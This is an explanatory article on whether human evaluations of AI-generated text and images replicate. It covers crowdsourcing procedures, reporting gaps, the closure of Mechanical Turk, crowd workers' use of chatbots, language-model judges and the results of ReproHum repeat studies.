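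In *GENIE*, Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021) built a similar system for translations, summaries and other texts. A researcher uploaded a model's outputs, and software posted them to Mechanical Turk and collected the scores. They wanted the evaluation to be "rolling", so that teams would not have to wait for an annual competition, and reproducible: "If repeated, it should give largely the same results."

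They published their procedure in unusual detail:

- Workers needed 5,000 completed tasks, a 99% approval rate and a location in a mainly English-speaking country, and had to pass a test.
- Pay was above $15 an hour.
- Tasks went online on weekdays at 10 a.m. Pacific Time.
- About 5% of the items were hidden tests with a correct answer, and another 5% had an answer that belonged to a different item.

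Evaluating one system cost roughly $350 to $600, and ten research groups submitted about 50 systems. The hidden tests mattered because a few careless workers can spoil many of the ratings. In one translation evaluation, the researchers removed only five of 88 workers, but in earlier trials such workers had completed up to half of the tasks.

Other researchers have made crowd studies easier to share. *LEGOEval* (2021) provides reusable Python code for evaluating chatbots with a crowd and uses it to reproduce earlier experiments. With the software in *Reproducible Subjective Evaluation* (2022), researchers can release a study's configuration and evaluation files so that others can repeat it.

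Replicability isn't always the main reason for using a crowd in a benchmark, however. Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) write in *HYPE*, a benchmark for AI-generated images, that a benchmark is "not useful if a researcher receives a different score when rerunning it", but they present crowdsourcing mainly as a way to save time and money. *The GENEA Challenge 2022* (2022), a gesture competition, used only a crowd because an earlier study had found no significant difference from laboratory results. That is an argument about validity rather than replicability, and a non-significant difference is weak support for it.

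### Repeating a procedure and getting the same result

A study can be easy to repeat and still give unstable results. Suppose three workers choose between two equally good systems. Anyone can run the study again, but the second run will produce the same winner only half the time. Conversely, a laboratory study that nobody can copy exactly may reach a conclusion that every other method would confirm. Publishing the code and instructions makes a study repeatable but doesn't make its results stable.

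In HYPE, workers saw 100 pictures of faces, half real and half made by an AI system, and said which were real. A system's score was the share of pictures that workers got wrong, so 50% meant that workers couldn't tell its faces from real ones. Thirty workers rated each system, which cost about $60.

| System | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 50.7% | 48.2–53.1% |
| ProGAN | 40.3% | 38.5–42.0% |
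| BEGAN | 10.0% | 7.2–13.3% |
| WGAN-GP | 3.8% | 3.2–5.7% |

*Scores for systems trained on celebrity faces, from Zhou and colleagues.*

To find the intervals, the researchers used bootstrapping. They drew 30 workers at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score, doing this 10,000 times. They described the measurements as "consistent and replicable". Bootstrapping estimates how much a score would vary with other workers from the same pool at the same time, but it cannot show how much it would vary a year later or on another platform.

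Different raters would probably rank these four systems in the same order because the gaps are so large, but the scores themselves might change. People who have since seen many AI-generated faces may find the old ones easier to spot, so a new system that scores 40% today could be better than ProGAN, even though their scores are the same. The screening rules also affect the scores. To take part, workers had to pass a test by correctly classifying at least 65% of the real pictures and 65% of the fake ones. A team with a lower pass mark would probably recruit less observant workers and get a higher score for the same system.

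Khashabi and colleagues set a stricter standard for replicability than Zhou and colleagues. They wanted results to hold across different groups of workers and over time, and they repeated a task on three days to check. They also wanted to give each system an absolute score, so that a new system could be compared with every earlier one. This works only if the crowd's standards stay the same.

A leaderboard can avoid relying on constant standards by asking raters to choose between two systems' outputs. Nagy and colleagues plan to combine such choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength:

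probability that A beats B = a / (a + b)

Here a and b are the strengths of systems A and B. Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, so A is 60/40 = 1.5 times as strong as B. In another study, raters prefer B to C 70% of the time, so B is 70/30 = 2.33 times as strong as C. A is then 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5 times as strong as C, so raters should prefer A to C 3.5/4.5 = 78% of the time, even if no study has compared the two. A difference in strictness between the studies doesn't affect this prediction, but it could be wrong if the raters' tastes differed, for example if the second group cared more about smooth movement than the first.

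Such comparisons require the old systems' outputs. The organisers of the first GENEA competition, described in *A large, crowdsourced evaluation of gesture generation systems on common data* (2021), released every motion clip so that later researchers could show old and new systems side by side. But for the 24 papers that Nagy and colleagues reviewed, nobody had released the videos that raters saw. Releasing clips is one of the most useful steps towards an extendable benchmark, but it isn't an advantage specific to crowdsourcing, because a laboratory can show saved clips just as easily.

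### The laboratory's reply

Laboratories can publish their procedures too. For comparison, Naderi and colleagues used laboratory ratings from contributors to an international competition, who had followed the P.800 standard for speech tests.

Laboratories can also share software. Jonell and colleagues used the same web page for all their laboratory and online groups, and everyone judged five practice pairs before the real ones. Another laboratory could load that page, buy the same headphones and follow the same script. In this respect it could repeat the original conditions more closely than a second crowd study, because online workers' devices and surroundings vary between runs.

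The people are harder to copy. A second crowd study usually has new participants too, but it can recruit them from the same pool. This matters little when the task is to detect a crackle in a recording, which listeners in Stockholm and Toronto probably hear in much the same way, but it matters more when the task is to judge whether a joke is funny.

Some researchers prefer a few carefully observed people to a large crowd. *Seeing is not always believing* (2023) tested whether people could recognise AI-generated images. Its main results came from 50 participants who each answered 100 questions in a quiet, monitored setting. Because everyone completed the whole test, each person's answers amount to a small repetition of the experiment, so a reader can check whether the finding holds from person to person. The 50 participants might still share habits that people elsewhere don't have.

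The researchers also collected 1,085 questionnaires from a crowd, which they described as "noisy". The crowd was right 49.9% of the time, about the same as chance. But the monitored participants had to justify every decision and the crowd did not, so any gap between the groups could come from this difference in the task as well as from the setting.

### What papers leave out

Papers on crowd studies often omit details that others would need to repeat the work. *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues, 2021) lists 39 details that affect whether others can repeat or assess an experiment, chosen with advice from ten experts. It checks 171 papers published between 2013 and 2020 for 38 of these details. On average, the papers reported 49.9% of the details that applied to them.

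| Part of the checklist | More often reported | Less often reported |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental design | Source of the items (65%) | Dates and times (15%), handling of returning workers (27%) |
| Crowd | Who could take part (62%) | How researchers obtained a varied sample (13%) |
| Task | Pay or other reward (84%), instructions (61%) | Time limit (38%), source code (4%) |
| Quality control | Rules for rejecting answers (64%) | Training (34%), set-up of questions with known answers (29%) |
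| Outcome | Number of participants (90%) | Demographics (35%), the collected answers (9%) |
| Researchers and platform | Platform (at least 70%) | Fair pay (22%), informed consent (16%) |

*Selected items from the checklist by Ramírez and colleagues, with the share of papers that reported them. Each share excludes papers to which the item did not apply.*

On the checklist, authors state where in the paper or its supplements each detail appears. Lack of space only partly explains why details are missing. Short papers included a median of 42% of the details and long papers 52%, and only 15 of the 171 papers had supplementary material. Some published links no longer worked.

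The survey covered crowd experiments in general, so evaluations of AI outputs could be better or worse. The gesture papers had similar gaps, though. They rarely described who the raters were and didn't specify which clips the researchers had selected.

Omitting when a study ran can matter because the workers online in the morning can differ from those online at night. In *Challenges and strategies for running controlled crowdsourcing experiments*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2020) showed what can happen without careful controls. They posted 16 versions of a document-classification task on the platform Figure Eight and collected 6,993 judgements from 631 workers. Workers in Venezuela, Egypt and Ukraine supplied almost half of the judgements. About 38% of workers returned for another version, and they were faster but no more accurate. Between two runs of one version, decision time fell from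 24 to 14 seconds, even though the comparison included only new workers. Accuracy changed little across the experiments, so the differences in speed didn't necessarily make the answers worse.

Some influences on crowdsourced results are hard to record or copy. One expert in the 2021 survey suggested that workers might be more enthusiastic about a task from NASA than one from an unknown researcher. Another pointed out that Figure Eight passed tasks on to some 50 other platforms. Few papers mentioned this, so a second team could follow the published method exactly and still reach different workers.

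### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Even a fully described study cannot be repeated on a platform that has closed. Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers in July 2026, two months before the closure on September 30. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reports that existing customers had 35 days' notice. Amazon gave no specific reason and, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026), named no official replacement. The closure also ends researchers' access to the workers through Amazon's other data-labelling services, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's closure notice.

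HYPE, GENIE and the HANNA story ratings all used Mechanical Turk, so nobody can repeat them with the same pool. GENIE's software even posted tasks directly to the platform. Another team could rewrite the code for Prolific and keep the instructions and pay, but it could not keep the entry requirements. A rule such as "5,000 completed tasks and a 99% approval rate" refers to a record on Mechanical Turk, and 5,000 tasks on another platform may indicate a different kind of experience. The 12 workers whom Zhang and colleagues carefully selected are also no longer available through the marketplace.

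A worker and organiser quoted by The Next Web said that many workers had already moved to competing platforms. A study repeated on one of those platforms may therefore include some of the same people, but a researcher cannot reconstruct the old pool from them.

Changing platforms can change the ratings. Qarout, Checco and colleagues (2019) found in *Platform-Related Factors in Repeatability and Reproducibility of Crowdsourcing Tasks* that data quality was stable over time on one platform but differed significantly between platforms. Lechler and colleagues' comparison of Mechanical Turk and Prolific suggests that a ranking may stay the same across platforms even if the scores change.

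If a crowdsourcing platform closes, a study that follows a written standard is easier to repeat elsewhere than one that relies on code for that platform's website. Naderi and colleagues, for example, followed the same crowd standard on three platforms. A university laboratory can also close or lose its funding, but one company's decision would not end laboratory studies everywhere.

### Did a person give the answer?

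A repeated study also needs workers who do the task themselves. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (Chan, Di and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used a language model when asked to summarise a text. Some kept using one after researchers told them not to. News reports about the closure turned this estimate into a claim that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk's workers used AI for their tasks. That claim is too broad, because summarising is the kind of task for which a chatbot saves the most effort.

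Later estimates of AI use vary widely by platform. In surveys with 250 participants in total, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found rates of AI-assisted answers ranging from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. The study also tested measures to prevent AI use, including asking people not to use it and blocking copy and paste. These reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the data, possibly because a person who would have used a chatbot may give a careless answer without one.

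The largest study is more reassuring, at least about Prolific. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) surveyed 2,500 workers and examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used ChatGPT every week. It matched these histories with 712,930 Prolific submissions, about 1,750 per person, made between December 2022 and February 2026. AI-assisted submissions were rare, but researchers routinely approved them. Most earlier estimates relied on workers' own reports or on detection software, so direct records are a clear improvement. But ChatGPT histories don't show the use of other chatbots, and people who share their histories may be less likely than others to have used AI for their submissions.

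In a more extreme case, an AI agent could open the study in a browser and complete it with no human involvement. Xu and Malkin found no such agents among their participants. The study of ChatGPT histories cites research estimating that they make up at most 1% of respondents on most platforms.

Most of this evidence is about surveys and written answers. Workers rating short items have less reason to use a chatbot, since clicking on a score is quicker than asking a chatbot for one, but a chatbot would save them from reading a long story or report.

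Cheating is also harder to detect in a rating task. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 researchers who had noticed AI use described what gave it away, most often an AI-like writing style (64%) and overly fluent or generic answers (43%). A score out of 5 contains no text that could show these signs. Some researchers block copy and paste as a countermeasure, but this does little to stop a worker from reading the chatbot's score and clicking on the same number. In a laboratory, an experimenter can ask people to put their phones away.

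Workers' use of AI could even make a crowd study look more replicable. If many workers in two separate crowds consult the same chatbot, the crowds' average scores will be similar partly because both reflect the chatbot's ratings. If the developer updates the chatbot between the two runs, the result may change even though people's opinions have not.

### Are model raters the most replicable of all?

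If ease of repetition were all that mattered, researchers would do best to use a language model openly as the rater, since this requires no recruitment, attention checks or participant pool. If the model's weights can be downloaded, anyone with the same file, instructions and settings can run it again years later. A model available only through a company's website is harder to preserve, because the company can change or withdraw it, as Amazon withdrew Mechanical Turk.

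But a model can repeat its scores almost perfectly and still disagree with people, as Beluga-13B did on the HANNA stories. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, a 2026 study, tested two small open models as judges. A version of GPT-2 wrote 300 answers to questions about facts, mathematics, reasoning and other subjects. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and each of the two judges scored it three times.

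| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the average human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

LLaMA was the more consistent judge, but its scores were further from people's. Noise in the human ratings explains very little of this gap, because two people's scores correlated at 0.967 on average. That is far higher than in most of the crowd studies, perhaps because such a small model's answers are often plainly good or bad. The judges' performance also depended on the subject. LLaMA's scores correlated with people's at 0.592 for factual questions but only 0.026 for mathematics.

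Both judges are small and well behind current models, so these correlations are weak evidence about the best judges available today. In a small test by Zhang and colleagues in 2023, GPT-4 already came much closer to experts. The high consistency is also less impressive than it looks, because repeated runs share one model's biases. Switching to a different model is a closer equivalent to recruiting new people, and these two judges' scores correlated at only 0.531.

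## What has happened when human evaluations were repeated?

When researchers have repeated human evaluations, the AI systems have often ranked in much the same order, but scores and agreement between raters have changed considerably, and a few rankings have reversed. Crowd studies haven't clearly replicated better than studies with experts or other small groups. The number of raters, the difficulty of the question and the size of the gap between systems seem to matter more.

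### Repeating a crowd study

Iskender and colleagues ran two crowd studies of their 50 German summaries. Three workers rated each summary in the first study, and 24 did in the second. To compare equal numbers of ratings, they took the first three for each summary from the second study. The averages of these ratings correlated with those from the first study at 0.50 to 0.59, depending on the question. When they instead picked three of the 24 ratings at random, 100 times, the correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.75.

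The two studies also differed in design. In the first, workers rated two summaries per task and never saw the forum posts. In the second, they rated one summary per task and then answered three extra questions with the posts on screen. A worker who came back for another summary therefore knew to expect the extra questions and might already have read the posts.

The small number of raters is enough to explain most of the mismatch, though. In the random split of the 24 ratings, the two halves' averages correlated at 0.63 to 0.87 across all nine questions, and at 0.80 to 0.87 on the six that both studies asked. Applied to those six, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that two sets of three ratings would correlate at about 0.50 to 0.63, close to the agreement between the two studies. The prediction is rough, partly because the researchers had used scores from the first study to choose the 50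 summaries.

Splitting one study in half is a weaker test than running a second study, because many of the 46 workers probably contributed to both halves. Splitting, like bootstrapping, also cannot detect a change that affects the whole crowd, such as the day-to-day shifts in Karpinska and colleagues' story ratings.

*QAScore* (2022) describes a human evaluation that the researchers ran twice in full. Mechanical Turk workers read a passage with a highlighted answer and rated questions that might lead to that answer. Ten of the 11 sets of questions came from AI systems and one from people. To screen the workers, the researchers added damaged copies of some questions, in which software had replaced a few words with unrelated text. They kept only workers who scored the damaged copies significantly lower than the originals. The scores from the two runs correlated at 0.955.

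That is much higher than for the German summaries, but averaging over many questions removes much of the random error, and the systems ranged from an old neural network to human writers. The same team also ran both studies, so it already knew how the first one was done.

Changing the platform is riskier, but Qarout and colleagues traced some of the differences between platforms to task design. They also tested changes that counteract these differences, so researchers can control part of the problem.

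### How many evaluations can anyone repeat?

The largest test of replicability in this field is ReproHum, a British-funded project in which more than 20 research groups repeat published evaluations of AI-generated text. It planned over 50 coordinated repeats, according to *ReproHum investigating reproducibility of human evaluations in natural language processing*, a project page from the Spanish research centre CiTIUS.

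In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) had more difficulty than expected finding suitable studies to repeat. They started with 177 papers from two leading venues between 2018 and 2022. They removed papers with no new human evaluation, and those whose evaluation would cost more than $2,000, take place over a long period or need specialists such as doctors. That left 116 papers.

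Only about 5% of these papers contained enough public information for someone else to repeat the study. The researchers then emailed the authors up to three times, trying co-authors if necessary, and obtained the missing details for 20 papers, or 17%.

As a check, they examined another 20 randomly chosen papers using only public information. They found both the texts that raters judged and the form they filled in for only one of the 20. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from almost none to about a quarter. But the 26 experiments in those papers support the general picture. The total number of raters was clear for only 14 of them, and any instructions beyond the basics were clear for only three.

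Conferences have introduced checklists to improve reporting, but Mei and colleagues point out that authors complete them without outside checks and that reviewers rarely audit the answers.

Belz and colleagues also found faults in the experiments they were preparing to repeat, including reporting mistakes, script errors and researchers intervening by hand while a study was running. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023) explains that the team had to rethink its whole approach because of the project's early findings. At first, the groups repeating the experiments tried to copy every detail. From 2024 they accepted that this was impossible, and groups repeating the same experiment used the same agreed substitute for any missing detail.

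The remaining experiments were relatively cheap, and their authors had answered questions and shared materials. These experiments may therefore replicate better than a typical published evaluation.

### What counts as success?

The groups reported their results through ReproNLP, a yearly exercise in which each group repeats an experiment and the organisers compare the outcomes. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, describe four ways to measure success:

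- how close each system's scores are in the original and the repeat
- how strongly the two sets of system scores correlate
- how well the two groups of raters agree on labels for the same items
- what share of the pairs of systems come out in the same order

CV*, a version of the coefficient of variation adapted for very few measurements, measures how close the scores are. With one original and one repeat, it is almost exactly the gap between the two scores as a percentage of their average, after shifting the scale to start at zero. For example, if a score falls from 4.71 to 3.85 on a scale from 1 to 5, the shifted scores are 3.71 and 2.85, which gives a CV* of 26. Belz and colleagues call values up to about 10 good, values between about 10 and 30 medium, and higher values poor.

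CV* can be misleading if the aim is to choose the better system. Suppose two systems score 4.0 and 3.0 in the original evaluation, then 3.0 and 2.0 in the repeat because the second group of raters was stricter. The gap between the systems hasn't changed, but CV* is 40 for the first system and 66 for the second. If two systems instead score 3.1 and 3.0 and then swap scores, CV* is only 5 for each, although the higher-scoring system has changed.

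### The latest results

The 2025 edition covered eight repeats of six experiments.

| What raters judged | Raters in the original and the repeat | Pairs of systems in the same order | Average CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries in another language | 7 and 7 | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| Paraphrases, first repeat | Crowd of unknown size and 120 | 6 of 6 | 5 |
| Paraphrases, second repeat | Crowd of unknown size and 120 | 6 of 6 | 5 |
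| Questions about children's stories | 5 and 5 | 3 of 3 | 26 |
| Summaries of long documents, first repeat | 4 and 4 | 1 of 1 | 43 |
| Summaries of long documents, second repeat | 4 and 4 | 0 of 1 | 23 |
| Sentences rewritten in another style | 6 and 6 | 6 of 15 | 30 |
| Errors in scientific definitions | 2 and 2 | 1 of 3 | 59 |

*Results from Belz and colleagues' 2025 overview. For the definitions, an error counts only if both raters reported it.*

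Five of the eight repeats kept every pair of systems in the same order. The measures can conflict, though. Of the two repeats about long documents, the one with scores closer to the original's had the opposite winner. But the two systems were practically tied, with average ranks of 1.49 and 1.46 when raters ranked two summaries as first or second. The stable ranking probability that Riley and colleagues used for translation avoids this problem by considering only differences that were significant in the first study.

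Much of the failure to replicate the result for rewritten sentences comes from one system. Its score for preserving the original meaning fell from 90 to 46 out of 100, which moved it from first of six systems to last and reversed all five of its comparisons. Four of the other systems had scored within 1.5 points of one another in the first evaluation, so their order meant little.

For disputed results, Belz and colleagues also had several language models do the raters' task. On the scientific definitions, the models' ratings agreed closely with the original study and disagreed with the repeat. On the long documents, the models' ratings agreed with the original and the first repeat, but their average ranks differed by only 0.02. These results are a useful hint, but language models can share the original raters' biases.

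Belz and colleagues' combined table for 2023 to 2025 covers 26 evaluations, each of a single quality such as fluency. They classed eight as replicating well, 13 moderately and five poorly. They expected the 2025 edition to be the last, and there seems to have been no 2026 edition.

These results look better than those from before ReproHum. In a 2023 paper, Belz and colleagues reviewed earlier repeats and found that none had kept the full ranking of systems on every quality it tested. The ranking on a single quality stayed the same in only three of 13 comparisons. However, the newer experiments were selected much more strictly.

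### Two crowd repeats of one paper

A 2021 paper by Puduppully and Lapata introduced Macro, a system that writes reports of baseball and basketball games from tables of statistics. Mechanical Turk workers evaluated it in two ways, and different research groups repeated each evaluation on the same platform.

In the first evaluation, workers counted how many facts in a report the statistics supported and how many they contradicted. Watson and Gkatzia (2023), in *Unveiling NLG Human-Evaluation Reproducibility*, repeated the basketball half with 167 workers, using the original form and explanatory notes.

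| Reports by | Supported facts, original | Supported facts, repeat | Contradicted facts, original | Contradicted facts, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.63 | 4.00 | 0.07 | 1.53 |
| Template | 7.57 | 6.32 | 0.08 | 1.36 |
| ED+CC | 3.92 | 5.10 | 0.91 | 1.90 |
| RBF-2020 | 5.08 | 4.95 | 0.67 | 1.76 |
| Macro | 4.00 | 4.55 | 0.27 | 1.53 |

*Average number of facts per report, from Watson and Gkatzia.*

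The second crowd found far more errors in every kind of report, including those written by people, and no system still differed significantly from Macro in contradicted facts. Agreement (alpha) fell from 0.44 to −0.12 for supported facts and from 0.42 to 0.12 for contradicted ones. The repeat failed by these measures, but 17 of the 20 pairs kept their order when each column is read as a ranking. The second crowd's ratings were much noisier, but their averages still contained a good part of the original result.

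Watson and Gkatzia then gave a small part of the task to 17 colleagues and students with experience in AI. None of them failed an attention check, while the crowd had failed 121. Their alphas were also much higher, at 0.65 and 0.56. This is some evidence for using local raters, but they judged only 20 reports, half of them about baseball, so the texts differed too. They also worked unsupervised and returned their answers by email, so the result is evidence about the choice of raters rather than laboratory conditions. Two reports per system for each sport are too few to establish whether the original ranking was right.

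In the second evaluation, workers chose the better of two reports for grammar, coherence and lack of repetition. Van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues (2023) repeated it in *How reproducible is best-worst scaling for human evaluation?*, collecting 1,800 choices from 216 workers and paying more than twice the original rate. Agreement (alpha) fell from 0.47 to between 0.04 and 0.20, and the template system went from worst to best on all three qualities.

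Random clicking cannot fully explain this, because it would pull every system's score towards zero, but workers found the template reports significantly less repetitive than Macro's. The other four sources of reports, including the human writers, kept their order in 14 of the 16 comparisons where neither study had a tie. The two crowds therefore disagreed mainly about the template reports, and van Miltenburg and colleagues could not explain why. Formulaic reports may be dull but clear, and the two crowds may have given those qualities different weight.

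### Other repeats with many raters

Mahamood (2023), in *Reproduction of Human Evaluations in "It's not Rocket Science"*, repeated a crowd study in which workers judged whether continuations of stories were plausible after an idiom or a simile. Agreement fell from 0.68 to 0.39, but the results for human-written continuations and a baseline system were very close to the original. The results for two other systems moved by up to 20 points, though there were only 25 texts for similes, so a 20-point change there amounts to five texts. As in the original study, one of these systems did better on idioms and the other on similes.

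The most successful crowd repeats are the two *ReproHum* repeats of the paraphrase study, one of them by Arvan and Parde. People chose which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning to the original sentence. The four systems scored 58, −6, −12 and −39 in the original study, and no score moved by more than eight points in either repeat. The task was simple, there were 300 items, and each repeat had 120 raters.

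Two groups also repeated an evaluation of DExperts, a method for steering a language model's output, each with at least 90 people. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser (2024), in *ReproHum #0927-03*, could not reproduce the original fluency results. Their participants were less willing to call two texts equally fluent. In the other repeat, *ReproHum #0927-3*, participants rated DExperts as more fluent than the original raters had, but the competing methods' scores also rose.

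### Experts and students

The results of one study with only two raters held up well in three repeats. August and colleagues (2022) had two people with a background in language technology rate the fluency of 300 computer-generated scientific definitions from 1 to 4. van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues (2024), in *ReproHum*, repeated this with two doctoral students in the field, and then again with two members of their own team. Li, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *ReproHum #0033-3*, repeated it with a doctoral student and a linguist.

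| | Original | Doctoral students | Research team | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 3.71 | 3.12 | 3.62 | 3.02 |
| GeDi | 3.20 | 2.57 | 3.23 | 2.40 |
| DExperts | 2.33 | 2.28 | 2.27 | 1.81 |

*Average fluency of definitions by three systems. The middle two columns are from van Miltenburg and colleagues.*

SVM was significantly more fluent than the other two systems every time, even though agreement (alpha) fell from 0.63 to 0.52 for the doctoral students and to 0.45 for Li and colleagues' raters. The systems were so different that the result didn't depend on close agreement between raters. For example, one definition of distributed computing by DExperts began "An Internet-driven by-computing that portion of different computers".

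Another repeat in the 2025 overview also had two raters judge definitions from the same three systems, but asked whether the definitions contained factual errors. In the original, both raters found an error in 16% of SVM's definitions, 33% of GeDi's and 67% of DExperts'. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, which left little difference between the systems. Checking a scientific fact is harder than noticing broken English, and Belz and colleagues found that more demanding judgements tended to replicate worse across their repeats.

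High agreement between raters in a study does not guarantee that a repeat will produce similar results. In *With a Little Help from the Authors*, Plátek, Lango and Dušek (2023) repeated an evaluation of a program that looks for information missing from or added to German translations. Two students, both native German speakers, checked whether the program was right. They agreed with each other slightly more than the two original raters had (kappa 0.60 versus 0.53), and the broad conclusions held. But the share of reported omissions that raters judged real fell from 36.3% to 14.2%.

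About three quarters of that fall comes from passages where the missing information was redundant. The original raters counted 107 of these as omissions, while the students counted only seven and more often treated such translations as correct. Each pair was fairly consistent, but the two pairs applied different standards.

### Have crowd evaluations replicated better?

| Raters | What they judged | Agreement in the original and the repeat | Did the main result hold? |
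|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | Paraphrases | Not compared | Yes, twice |
| Crowd | Idioms and similes | 0.68 and 0.39 | Mostly |
| Crowd | Facts in sports reports | 0.44 and −0.12 (supported), 0.42 and 0.12 (contradicted) | Order mostly, significance partly |
| Crowd | Better sports report | 0.47 and 0.04 to 0.20 | No |
| Local colleagues and students | Facts in sports reports | 0.65 and 0.56 in one small study | Too small to tell |
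| Experts | Fluency of definitions | 0.63, then 0.52 and 0.45 | Yes, by both groups |
| Students | Translation errors | 0.53 and 0.60 (kappa) | Yes, but one figure fell by more than half |

*Individual repeats by type of rater. Agreement is alpha unless marked.*

These cases don't clearly show that either crowds or experts give more repeatable ratings. The closest match and the worst failure in the table both came from crowds, and the two successful repeats with experts tested the same easy comparison.

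Of the 26 evaluations in the 2025 overview, 14 had at least one repeat with 35 or more raters, and their median CV* is about 15. The other 12 all had seven raters or fewer, and their median is about 28. Large groups are mostly crowds, so this difference could at first look like evidence that crowd studies replicate better.

That reading has several problems. Averages of more ratings are more stable wherever the raters come from, so the advantage may come from having more raters. The original study of rewritten sentences was crowdsourced with only six raters, and it replicated badly. Five of the 14 large evaluations come from the same sports-report paper, and the figures mix comparisons of two studies with comparisons of three.

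The larger groups also compared texts with one another more often, in eight of their 14 evaluations, while the small groups did so in three of 12. Comparisons remove the effect of strictness, a major cause of high CV* values. That may be a good reason to ask for comparisons, but it isn't a benefit of crowdsourcing.

None of the individual repeats described here used supervised raters in a controlled room, which is the biggest gap in the evidence for choosing between a crowd and a laboratory. The repeats allow a rough comparison of crowds with experts and students, but they cannot show whether laboratory studies replicate better or worse than crowd studies.

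### Separating the possible causes

Too few ratings can make a repeat fail even if both teams did everything correctly. van Miltenburg and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the original comparison of sports reports had only a 64% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. An exact repeat has the same chance, so it would miss a real difference of that size 36% of the time. They cited advice from psychology that a repeat should have 2.5 times as many observations as the original, but ReproHum's rules required them to keep the number the same. Using the same number made the studies comparable but left some failures hard to interpret.

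Dinkar and colleagues investigated why their replication failed by asking more varied participants, asking the same participants again later and changing the definition of fluency. They concluded that the original study had collected too few ratings and that its question was probably ambiguous. They had no access to the original pool of raters, so using a different pool could also have contributed to the failure.

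Missing information affected nearly every case. The sports-report paper described no quality control for the comparison of reports, so van Miltenburg and colleagues had to rely on what its authors remembered. For the scientific definitions, nobody had the original fluency instructions, and one of Li and colleagues' raters considered factual accuracy when judging fluency. Mahamood had to rebuild the idiom form from the simile form. In the translation study, the original form no longer ran, and Plátek and colleagues could continue only because the original researchers had kept a working copy of the software.

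Errors in the original studies were common but explain less of the change in results. Plátek and colleagues found that the original script sometimes overwrote one answer with another, but this had removed less than 4% of the answers, and correcting it barely changed the figures. An error in the instructions for preparing the baseball reports was more serious. Van Miltenburg and colleagues could not tell what the original study had done, so they left those reports out.

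The fluency study shows the effect of the raters most clearly. The doctoral students and the research team used the same form, instructions and definitions, but SVM's average was 3.12 with one pair and 3.62 with the other. Changing the two raters moved the score by half a point, nearly as much as the fall from the original to the first repeat. Missing instructions may have contributed to that fall, but they aren't needed to explain it.

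One of the doctoral students agreed less with the other nine raters, on average, than anyone else did. The same student accidentally rated 90 of the definitions twice, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.85, so the disagreement was not just carelessness. The student had a stable view of fluency that few of the others shared, and in a study with two raters, the student's scores made up half of every average.
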